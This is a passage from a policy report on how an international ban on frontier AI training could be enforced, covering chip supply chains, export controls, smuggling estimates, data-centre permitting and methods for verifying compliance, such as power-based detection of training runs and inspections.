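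## Controlling chips and data centres

Only a few factories can make advanced AI chips, whereas anyone can copy a training method or a set of model weights. A large cluster of these chips also needs a building and a power supply that are hard to hide. For these reasons, Scher and colleagues built their draft treaty around chips. A government that controls the chip supply can restrict a developer before training starts.

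### From lithography machine to data centre

Chipmaking depends on lithography machines, which project the pattern of a circuit onto a disc of silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. Each machine costs roughly $200 million and contains mirrors that only the German company Zeiss can supply. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China.

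TSMC, in Taiwan, uses these machines to make the processors that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design, so a limit on its output would affect nearly every advanced AI chip made outside China. The processors need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that deliver data fast enough to keep a processor busy. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of it. TSMC then mounts processor and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon, a step called advanced packaging. Companies such as Foxconn, Dell and Supermicro build the finished chips into servers, which they ship to data centres.

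The table gives the leading company at each stage. The shares for manufacturing, memory and servers are estimates for 2025.

| Stage | Leading company | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% |
| Chip design | Nvidia (United States) | More than half of the AI computing power sold |
| Chip manufacturing | TSMC (Taiwan) | 70% of contract chipmaking revenue, and more for the most advanced chips |
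| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix (South Korea) | More than half |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | Most AI chips |
| AI servers | Foxconn (Taiwan) | 40%, by its own estimate |
| Ownership of AI chips | Google (United States) | 25% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 |

A small team of inspectors could track what ASML and TSMC produce. Servers are harder to follow because many companies assemble, resell and rent them, and most known smuggling began at this stage.

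### The largest sites and owners

According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest AI data centre in November was New Carlisle in Indiana, which Amazon built for Anthropic. It can supply about 1,037 megawatts to its computing hardware. Colossus 2, built by xAI, has about 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 824. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch bases its estimates on evidence such as satellite images, permits and visible cooling equipment. It expects about 80% of them to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top three could be wrong. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

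New Carlisle could run about 830,000 H100s if it used as much power per chip as Meta's Llama 3.1 cluster. The chips, working together at 40% of their peak speed, would perform 10²⁵ operations, the limit in the American bill, in a little over eight hours. In practice the site uses other chips and can divide them among many jobs, but a ban would leave the largest data centres with far more capacity than legal training runs could use.

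Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had the most, with the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. These figures count rented chips under the company that owns them. A researcher at Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at that time, out of about 16 million in operation worldwide. Orders to the five owners would therefore cover most of the world's AI chips, including many that the three developers rent, while orders to the developers alone would leave most chips unrestricted.

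The stock of chips is also very new. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that rate continues, the share of all computing power sold within the latest year is

1 − 1/2.5 = 60%

and the share from the latest two years is 84%. A government that began registering chips at the factory would have records of most of the world's computing power after a year, even if it never found an older chip. But this works only while sales keep growing. If a treaty stopped production before registration began, inspectors would have to search for the whole existing stock.

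### Export controls and changes of policy

An export control requires a licence to ship certain goods to certain buyers or countries. The United States also applies its controls to many chips made in Taiwan, on the ground that the factories use American technology.

The US Commerce Department began restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022. One of its criteria was how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia designed a version for China with slower connections. A year later the department replaced that criterion with performance density, which is computing power relative to chip size. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) adds that the new rules extended licensing requirements to 43 countries, because Chinese buyers could obtain chips through third countries.

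American policy has since changed direction several times. In April 2025 the department restricted the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, then lifted the restriction in July. In December it agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the much stronger H200. The government would receive 25% of the revenue, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

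*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 the department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. But Reuters reported that a Chinese university on a US export blacklist had bought H200s in October. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance suggested edits to the conditions the US government planned to attach to the sales. It is not clear whether officials accepted any of the edits.

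Most of these reversals needed no vote in Congress. This matters for a ban because a president who wants a trade deal can end a restriction that depends on presidential licensing policy.

### Three bills on chips

Congress is close to enacting stricter controls. Support grew in November after reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer that US authorities were investigating for smuggling.

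The MATCH Act would restrict sales to China of advanced etching tools and deep ultraviolet lithography machines, which are used to make chips. The lithography machines are an older type, but they can still make fairly advanced chips if a factory exposes the same layer several times. The version introduced in April gave allies 150 days to adopt similar rules before the United States imposed its own on their companies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026). The bill would cover whole companies such as Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, so they could no longer buy tools for an old factory and move them to a better one.

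An earlier draft would also have stopped ASML's staff from servicing restricted machines already in China. The current version allows servicing with American permission, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The concession matters because complex machines need regular maintenance and spare parts to keep working.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200. On 1 December, Lau and colleagues described the block as permanent, but a few days later Eastland wrote that it would last at least 18 months. The bill has changed a great deal since the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 in January. Kasanmascheff (2026) explains in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the bill as introduced gave Congress 30 days to block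 certain licences.

The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad. In one method, a chip answers a coded message from a server at a known location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond and must go both ways, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. A chip that replied that quickly to a server in Kuala Lumpur could not be in mainland China. A smuggler could disconnect the chip, but the lack of a reply would at least show that something was wrong.

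Nvidia and other companies had argued through an industry group that tracking chips was untested and might not be feasible. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require foreign companies that rent out its chips to install software that can report the chips' location. This weakens the industry's objection, although tracking that works when a customer cooperates may fail if a customer tampers with the equipment.

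None of the three bills had become law by 4 December. Eastland reports that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to add them to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so all three will probably become law.

The three measures would not restrict American developers, who could still buy as many chips as they can afford. The National reports that Amodei, who rejects a general pause, has urged Congress to pass all three. A worldwide ban could use the same tools, but would have to apply them to buyers in the United States too. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States, compared with about 10% to China.

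### Smuggling and prosecutions

About 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, according to the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). That is roughly a third of China's total computing power. The 90% confidence range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch estimated this figure in two ways. It first added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced that number to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling. Separately, it multiplied the estimated number of dealers in China by their likely sales. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000. Both rely on rough guesses, and Epoch thinks investigators may have detected from 10% to 80% of the diverted chips.

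Customs records provide some independent evidence of smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the difference, though some of it may arise because customs offices record goods in different ways.

In the largest criminal case, American prosecutors accuse several Supermicro employees of selling $2.5 billion of Nvidia-based servers to a front company. In the indictment, they allege that most of the servers went on to China, but they give a specific figure for only $510 million worth, which allegedly arrived in April and May 2025. No court has tested these claims yet.

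The Megaspeed investigation shows how slow enforcement can be. The company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. US authorities began investigating in 2024, but the Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed to its export blacklist until 23 November 2026. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. According to The Business Times, Huang conceded under oath on 1 December that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, but maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law.

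Smuggling on this scale would damage a ban more than it damages the present policy. The smuggled chips amount to about 3% of the world's AI computing power, so the United States keeps a very large lead. But 660,000 H100s is about 40 times as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.1, and even the low estimate is 18 times as many. The chips are spread among many buyers, which makes it hard to use them all for one model, but a government that wanted to break a ban would need only a small fraction of them.

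### Customer checks and rented chips

Until recently, Chinese companies could usually rent the chips they were not allowed to import. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast from January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel said that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was a top customer of several cloud companies, including Oracle and Google. He also said that much of the new data-centre capacity in Malaysia served Chinese firms.

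The Commerce Department responded with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The same limit applies to companies from other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule covers a single data centre or several linked ones, and can apply to chips already installed.

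Total processing performance is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with. For an H100 using 8-bit numbers, this comes to about 1,979 × 8, or 15,800. The limit therefore equals

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

which is close to the figure of 750 in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% of peak speed, 750 H100s would take more than a year to perform 10²⁵ operations but only about 39 days to perform 10²⁴. The rule makes it difficult to rent enough chips for a frontier model in one place, but a renter below the limit could still reach the point at which MIRI's draft prohibits training.

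Suppliers have to ask foreign data centres who their customers are and who owns them. If a data centre won't answer, the supplier is presumed to know that the chips are for a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The rule also covers a customer that trains a model on behalf of a Chinese company. The rule makes businesses do much of the checking, and they know their customers better than the government does, but they also lose money when they turn a customer away. A buyer could hide its ownership behind several shell companies or divide its orders among unconnected data centres.

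The rule adds licence requirements for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. Malaysia's trade minister has separately said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use.

A ban could use similar checks at home. Cloud companies already meter and bill their customers' use, so they could report anyone who rented enough chips for a prohibited training run. ControlAI's UK draft would require compute suppliers to keep records, which is a step towards such reporting. Customer checks would be much less useful against Google or Meta, which train models on their own chips and would have to report on themselves.

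### Chinese chipmaking

Foreign controls would lose most of their effect if China could make enough advanced chips itself, but it is still far from doing so. Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* attributes much of the gap to equipment controls, which have held SMIC to 7-nanometre technology, several generations behind TSMC's best. Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, the share could fall to around 1% by 2028. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

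These shares are low partly because Nvidia's output is growing so fast. Even a few per cent of that output probably amounts to hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents a year. China would struggle to match the United States in an open race, but it could train many models above 10²⁴ operations with chips made in China. A global ban would therefore need China's cooperation even if every smuggling route closed.

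Opponents of export controls warn that the controls will eventually strengthen Huawei. Huang argues that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected market where it can grow and improve its chips. He has an obvious commercial interest, and so far the controls on equipment and memory have held Huawei back more than a lack of customers has. But his argument is stronger over a longer period. Scher and colleagues also warn that the bottlenecks in chip supply may loosen if governments delay an agreement.

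### Grid connections, planning permits and local votes

A data centre needs planning permission from a local authority and usually a connection to the electricity grid. Both take time and leave public records. A national government could refuse them to very large AI sites, or grant them only to companies that followed safety rules. Andrew Gee's proposed halt to data centre construction in Australia comes closest to this.

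American communities have started to restrict data centres for other reasons. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures and supported new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to the completed count in National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Other totals differ. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* cites a tracking website that listed 45 measures. Chen (2026) reports in *Election results 2026* that Ballotpedia, an election reference site, counted at least 50 for the whole of 2026, and that 46 of the 47 decided had gone in favour of limits. In every count, the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings on large industrial projects.

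Few of the measures were permanent bans. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) found at least six outright bans, despite its headline. Many others cap a site's electricity use, often at 25 megawatts, or pause approvals for a period such as 180 days. One Kansas measure places a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

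The campaigns were mostly about electricity bills, water and pollution. Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) also describes long-standing anger in Black communities over who has to live beside polluting industry. The results are therefore poor evidence that voters fear superintelligence or want it banned. Even a site training a dangerous model would resolve many of their complaints if it ran on clean power and lowered local bills.

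Slade, Stockton and colleagues report in *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson* that Texas Governor Greg Abbott stopped new data centres from connecting to the grid during an energy audit. His successor, Gina Hinojosa, has promised an immediate statewide moratorium on new approvals and construction. Her plan would go further than Abbott's pause, which might not stop a company that generated its own power.

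Local opposition can still slow the industry's growth. WIRED's *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025) cites a count of $98 billion in projects that opponents blocked or delayed between March and June 2025. Most were only delayed, and a developer that loses in one town can apply in another.

A bipartisan bill in Congress would change federal permitting and protect households from higher electricity costs. The Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance it, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

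Local limits, like Gee's halt, do little to restrict existing sites. State law often protects approved projects, and National Law Review notes that existing data centres may become more valuable as new ones become harder to build. This would help the companies that already own the most computing power. They could also replace old chips with more efficient ones and train larger models on the same amount of electricity.

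A cap of 25 megawatts is too high to prevent advanced training. A site of that size could run about 20,000 H100s if it used as much power per chip as Meta's cluster, and those chips could perform 10²⁵ operations in about two weeks.

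## Checking that countries comply

A government can inspect data centres on its own territory, but it needs another country's consent to inspect data centres there. The United States and China would each suspect the other of building advanced AI in secret, so neither is likely to stop without verification, meaning a way to check that the other is keeping the agreement.

Scher and colleagues designed the MIRI draft for countries that distrust each other. Members would find existing AI chips, gather them in declared sites, track each new chip from the factory, and check what the chips at those sites are doing. An international organisation, the Coalition Technical Body, would collect declarations and coordinate inspections. The United States and China would also check each other with their own inspectors and intelligence agencies.

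Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight such proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and found that the proposals focus more on chips inspectors already know about than on hidden chips. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous training runs become smaller.

### The size of a forbidden training run

The fewer chips a violation needs, the harder it is to detect. An H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so at the draft's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP a single chip would need

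10²⁴ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds ≈ 79 years

A thousand chips could do the same work in about 29 days. Scher and colleagues estimate only 11.7 days because they assume that the developer uses 8-bit numbers and runs the chips at half their peak speed. They call this realistic but optimistic. Inspectors would be wise to plan for the shorter time, since a violator would have good reason to hurry.

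Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with 1,000 H100s draws about 1 megawatt. Over 29 days it would use about 700 megawatt-hours, as much as 65 American homes use in a year. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, that would cost $70,000. That is too little electricity to stand out in a country's energy statistics, so investigators would have to notice the site itself.

The table shows how the time and the visible signs change with the number of chips. The times use the slower speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

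| H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Power | Signs visible from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 100 MW | Very large site, often publicly known |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 10 MW | Cooling equipment unusual for a building of that size |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 1 MW | Cooling equipment that many ordinary buildings have |
| 100 | 9.5 months | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive |
| 16 | 5 years | 0.02 MW | Nothing distinctive |

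A higher cap would be much easier to verify. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare prohibit training only above 10²⁷ FLOP. A run of that size would occupy 79,000 H100s for a year, and a site that large is hard to hide. MIRI's lower cap gives more protection against dangerous models, but governments would have to look for much smaller sites. Those sites would also shrink over time. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after two years about 110 chips could do in a month the work that initially took 1,000.

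### Finding the chips that already exist

Each country's own authorities would search first, because they can demand sales records, question suppliers and enter buildings. Other members would then have to check that the search was honest. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) sorts methods into three groups: those that need little or no access to the suspected country, those that need its approval, and those that depend on rules about hardware. The first group matters most when a country is cheating, because that country can withhold its approval.

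Chip purchases are a good place to start checking compliance. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest but would still leave around a million chips with no known owner. Many of these probably belong to small companies with nothing to hide, but a million chips could fill a thousand sites, each large enough to break the cap within a month.

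A sales record also shows who bought a chip, but not necessarily where it is. Epoch had located just 15% of the chips, though it had looked only for very large data centres. Smuggled chips are even harder to trace, and Scher and colleagues propose using police stings and informants to find them.

Satellite images can be taken without a country's permission, and they work well for finding large data centres. In a test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a classifier built by Joshua Clymer recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. Four sites are too few to establish the size at which detection fails. Intelligence agencies may have better methods than public researchers, but nobody in the test was trying to hide a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could fully rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 or even 100,000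 chips, though they think the larger one would be difficult to hide.

Electricity use is a more ambiguous sign, because AI chips draw power steadily, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. An electricity company would notice a new load of 10 megawatts without knowing what it was for. Foreign investigators would also need the company's cooperation to see its records. Scher and colleagues think countries would share electricity data fairly readily because it is less sensitive than most intelligence. They suggest sending inspectors to any site with an unusually high load, including every aluminium smelter.

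That would be practical for large loads but not for small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that there are between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. These figures exclude ordinary commercial buildings that use similar amounts of power, which are far more numerous.

The people who build and run a small site may be the best source of evidence about it. Electricians, cooling engineers and chip suppliers learn something about the site, and some of them may fear superintelligence. The MIRI draft would void any secrecy contract that prevented them from reporting a violation, and would offer them and their families asylum. Scher and colleagues also consider paying informants but warn that governments might see this as rewarding their citizens for disloyalty. A small project needs fewer staff, so fewer people could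 report it. A false or mistaken report could also send inspectors to the wrong place.

Several weak signs can add up to a strong one. If three independent methods each had a 50% chance of revealing a site, the chance that at least one of them would succeed is

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%

But the methods are not fully independent, because a smaller site uses less power, employs fewer people and needs less visible cooling. The real figure for a small site would therefore be lower than calculated.

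### Declaring chips and inspecting suspected sites

Under the draft, any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s must be at a declared site that inspectors can visit. Chips count as a group if they are in the same place, are connected by fast network links, or work together on one task. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Scher and colleagues calculate that, under their faster assumptions, 16 H100s would take two years to reach the cap on training, so a violation at that scale would be possible but slow.

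Members would have 120 days to gather these chips and register their locations, types, quantities and serial numbers with the technical body. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified that they had been destroyed, since somebody might repair them. Large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a shared facility and use them remotely, as many cloud customers already do.

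The timetable in the draft's appendix is less demanding than the 120-day deadline in the treaty text. Authorities would start monitoring clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They would then have about two years to find the rest. Under the 120-day deadline, a government that was searching honestly could violate the treaty because of a few university clusters it had not yet found. Negotiators would have to choose between the two timetables.

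Inspectors can compare serial numbers on the register with sales records and with the chips they find on site. A complete count confirms that the declared chips are present but cannot rule out undeclared ones. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an asymmetric burden of proof. Inspectors can disprove a country's declaration by finding one hidden cluster, but they cannot confirm it with any single inspection.

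A member that suspects an undeclared site could request a challenge inspection. The host country would have to open the site within 24 hours of the decision to inspect. Until then, foreign officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country would have to accept up to 20 such inspections a year, which may be enough to follow up specific intelligence but far too few to search thousands of possible sites.

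The voting rule is a more serious weakness. A challenge inspection needs consensus on the Executive Council, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of their own territory. Scher and colleagues say they modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council vote to stop it. A veto would at least make other countries suspicious. A treaty could also treat refusal as a violation in itself, though it would be simpler to deny the inspected country a vote.

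### Tracking new chips

New chips are easier to track because few factories can make them. Inspectors would follow the chips through every stage of production to a declared site and compare the number that left one stage with the number that arrived at the next. A factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

Members could normally sell chips to one another, but the Executive Council would have to approve each sale of chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues treat the two differently because chips last only a few years, while a factory could supply a country long after that country had left the agreement. The technical body would normally refuse sales of either to countries outside the agreement.

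Small errors in these counts would matter. If factories made the equivalent of 10 million H100s a year, roughly what recent sales imply, a 1% discrepancy would be equivalent to 100,000 H100s. It might come from theft, poor records or confusion over how many defective chips a factory had thrown away. Inspectors would also need to recognise AI chips, which is hard from the outside, though today's AI chips have unusually large memory.

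Koopmanschap and Barten are fairly confident about monitoring chip production, because no country could now build a secret factory for frontier chips and governments could stop production altogether if tracking failed. But tracking production doesn't cover chips made before the tracking began. These soon become a small share of the total in a growing market, but Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share.

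### Telling training from inference

The draft allows companies to keep running their existing models, so heavy chip use at a declared site is not suspicious in itself. Inspectors have to work out whether the chips are training a model or only running one.

In training, the chips process a batch of text, exchange corrections and start the next batch together, often every few seconds, so network traffic and power use rise and fall in a regular pattern. The timing of inference depends on when users send requests, and inference needs much less communication between servers.

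A power meter outside the chips can detect this pattern. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a detector based on the Viterbi algorithm, which finds the most likely sequence of hidden states behind a series of noisy measurements. The researchers hid training inside a declared inference workload, disguising it in many ways, and the detector caught most of these runs within a day. It can repeat its statistical test as new data arrive without producing more false alarms, which is useful for a meter that runs all year.

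A day is soon enough to interrupt a run on 1,000 chips, but not one at a site with 100,000, which could reach the cap in seven hours. The result also applies only to training in which the chips take each step together.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a related method that measures the electric current flowing into a chip. The measurements come from a single chip model, Nvidia's H200 NVL, and include training, inference and work unrelated to AI. This is a useful start, but other companies' chips may behave differently, and measurements in a large data centre would be much noisier than on a test bench.

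Even perfect detection of training would not be enough to prove a violation, because runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval. A cluster of 1,000 H100s can perform that many operations in about seven hours. Inspectors would therefore have to estimate the size of a run as well as detect it. Before a larger run within the cap could begin, American and Chinese inspectors at the site would read the code and examine the data, and inspectors from both countries would have to approve the run in writing.

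Physical limits at the largest sites are a way to avoid relying on detection. Scher and colleagues suggest connecting chips with slow cables, which would allow inference but make large-scale training impractical. This works with the training methods of 2025, but later methods might need less communication between chips, which is one reason the draft also restricts research.

Another check is to repeat some of the work. The operator declares what its chips did, and the technical body reruns a sample of the calculations on computers it trusts. If the declaration is false, the results should differ. But chips can give slightly different answers even when they repeat the same calculation, so inspectors would have to decide how large a difference to accept.

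*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes that, alongside these repeat runs, inspectors add up the computation a site has declared and compare the total with an estimate from power meters and other sensors. The figures would have to be very precise, because at a site with 100,000 H100s, a 1% uncertainty could hide the output of 1,000 chips, which is enough to complete a forbidden run in a month.

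None of these methods shows whether an existing model is doing something dangerous, such as designing a more capable successor. Scher and colleagues consider this much harder to verify. In August 2025 they thought it mattered less, because models at the time did not seem able to advance AI research substantially. That judgement looks weaker now that Claude writes most of the code Anthropic adds to its systems.

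*Beyond Training* (2026) identifies five measures that would do most to control inference under an international agreement. Three depend on cryptography. A sealed part of a chip could certify what it had run, digital signatures could record which outside tools a model had used, and a certificate could confirm the results of capability tests. The other two are monitoring inference spread over several sites and confining it to particular countries. A country could rely on these certificates only if it trusted the chips and keys behind them.

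### Which methods are ready

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into the chips. Two use devices outside the chips, one to tap the network that connects them and the other to measure quantities such as power. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. A complete version of any layer could in principle verify compliance alone, so a violator would have to get past all six. The methods that depend on people need little preparation. Baker and colleagues warn that states could probably get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress, and they give no date for that.

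Harack and colleagues judge that compliance with rules on data-centre computing cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, including that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres and that algorithms may improve quickly. Most of the work would go into making simple monitoring devices and building a special data centre that rival states could both trust.

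Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI produced the broadest catalogue of verification measures, first published in 2024. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that a verifier needs to know where AI chips are, how their owners use them and what the resulting models can do. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the catalogue contains up to a hundred separate measures. The catalogue is more useful as a list of options than as a plan, because a government could not pay for every measure and some do the same job.

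For features built into chips, Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate by Onni Aarne and two colleagues, who estimated that versions able to withstand a capable state acting in secret would take two to five years to develop, and weaker ones only months. Scher and colleagues saw little progress over the following year, so they kept the same range. They think replacing or modifying the old chips could then take another one to two years.

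| Method | Proponents' view of its readiness | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Usable with little preparation (Baker and colleagues) | Few people may know, and they may lie or stay silent |
| Inspectors and cameras at declared sites | Usable from the start (Scher and colleagues) | They cannot see undeclared sites |
| Power sensors and network taps | Could fit existing chips, but technical problems remain (Baker and colleagues) | Imprecise measurements and tampering |
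| Strong security features in chips | Two to five years, plus time to install them (Scher and colleagues) | Flaws in the chip or distrust of its maker |
| Rules on data-centre computing as a whole | Not verifiable today, but verifiable after five years of serious effort (Harack and colleagues) | Depends on the methods above |

These views are not fully independent. Scher also co-wrote the report by Harack and colleagues, and Miles Brundage worked on both that report and the one by Baker and colleagues. All of these views are forecasts about equipment that engineers have barely begun to test.

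Scher and colleagues nevertheless believe their agreement would work if governments adopted it now, because the draft has a crude fallback. If inspectors cannot tell what a group of chips is doing, the owner has to switch the chips off, and inspectors make sure they stay off. Harack and colleagues ask whether states could verify detailed rules while data centres continue to do sensitive work, which is a harder problem. A government could therefore start with MIRI's approach before the technology was ready, but it might have to shut down many useful services.

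Baker and colleagues designed their methods for activity that uses thousands of chips over several months, so the same sensors might also miss a run as small as one at MIRI's cap. Even 2,000 chips for two months would amount to about 330 chip-years, four times the 79 chip-years in a run at the cap.

### Inspection and secrecy

Evidence that proves compliance can also reveal secrets. It could expose a company's training methods, its customers' data, or its model weights, which a rival could use at once. A government may use the same chips for military or intelligence work. It may also hesitate to tell a rival where its data centres are, especially since chips concentrated in fewer places are easier to disable, which Scher and colleagues list as an advantage of their plan. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a scheme suited to road traffic data might not work for state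 secrets or the formula for Coca-Cola.

Inspectors can protect secrets by limiting what they measure. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors outside former missile factories could weigh large vehicles that left, and in some cases X-ray them, but did not go inside. Similarly, a power meter at a data centre records how much electricity the chips use without recording a user's question or a model's weights. Limited measurements leave more doubt than access to the chips themselves, which would expose more secrets.

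The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals in nuclear facilities. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines whether each of the agency's methods could be used for AI. Cameras and seals could show whether anyone had moved or opened a server. But nuclear material can leave traces that inspectors find years later, whereas a finished computation may leave none, so inspectors would have to monitor chips continuously.

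Both sides also need to trust the equipment. China would have reason to suspect a sensor made in the United States of spying, and the United States would have the same worry about a Chinese one. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre whose hardware and software both sides have examined. It could run checks on confidential data and release only the answer, such as whether a training run had stayed within the cap. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that tools like this could make agreements credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. However, it would be difficult for each side to be sure the other had not hidden a flaw in an extremely complex machine.

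*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a partial solution to that difficulty. Its method records all data passing between a cluster and the outside world, without needing a processor that both sides trust. Inspectors could later compare the record with what the operator had declared. The record alone would not show whether the work was legal, so someone would still have to examine the declared workloads.

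The MIRI draft adds legal safeguards. Inspectors could not take data or storage devices away from a training site, and the technical body would log their access to sensitive files. But the body would also have to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. A French company that declared a training run might reasonably worry about who would see its code. Scher and colleagues think both governments would insist on analysing the evidence themselves if the body offered to share only its conclusions.

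For military and intelligence sites, the draft allows fewer visits by foreigners and more automated monitoring. This would make the agreement easier for governments to accept, but it would rely on the least mature technology where a secret state project would be most likely. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that other members might consider the special treatment unfair.

National intelligence avoids some of these problems because it does not need the other country's permission. Members would promise not to interfere with each other's satellites or conceal violations from them. But intelligence is hard to share, since a government that reveals how it learned about a hidden data centre may lose the source. The United States would have to persuade China itself to agree to a challenge inspection there, perhaps with evidence it could not show without risking its source.

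## Development and research that need no large data centre

Some work towards superintelligence could continue without a large data centre, even if inspectors found them all. Developers could link many small sites over the internet, modify a published model, or look for better algorithms using a few chips. The value of a ban depends partly on how far these developers could get after the largest companies stopped.

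### Training across many smaller sites

During training, chips have to keep exchanging their corrections to the model, or their copies of it drift apart. In *Agora* (2026), Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues put the speed of the links inside a data centre at hundreds of gigabits a second. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

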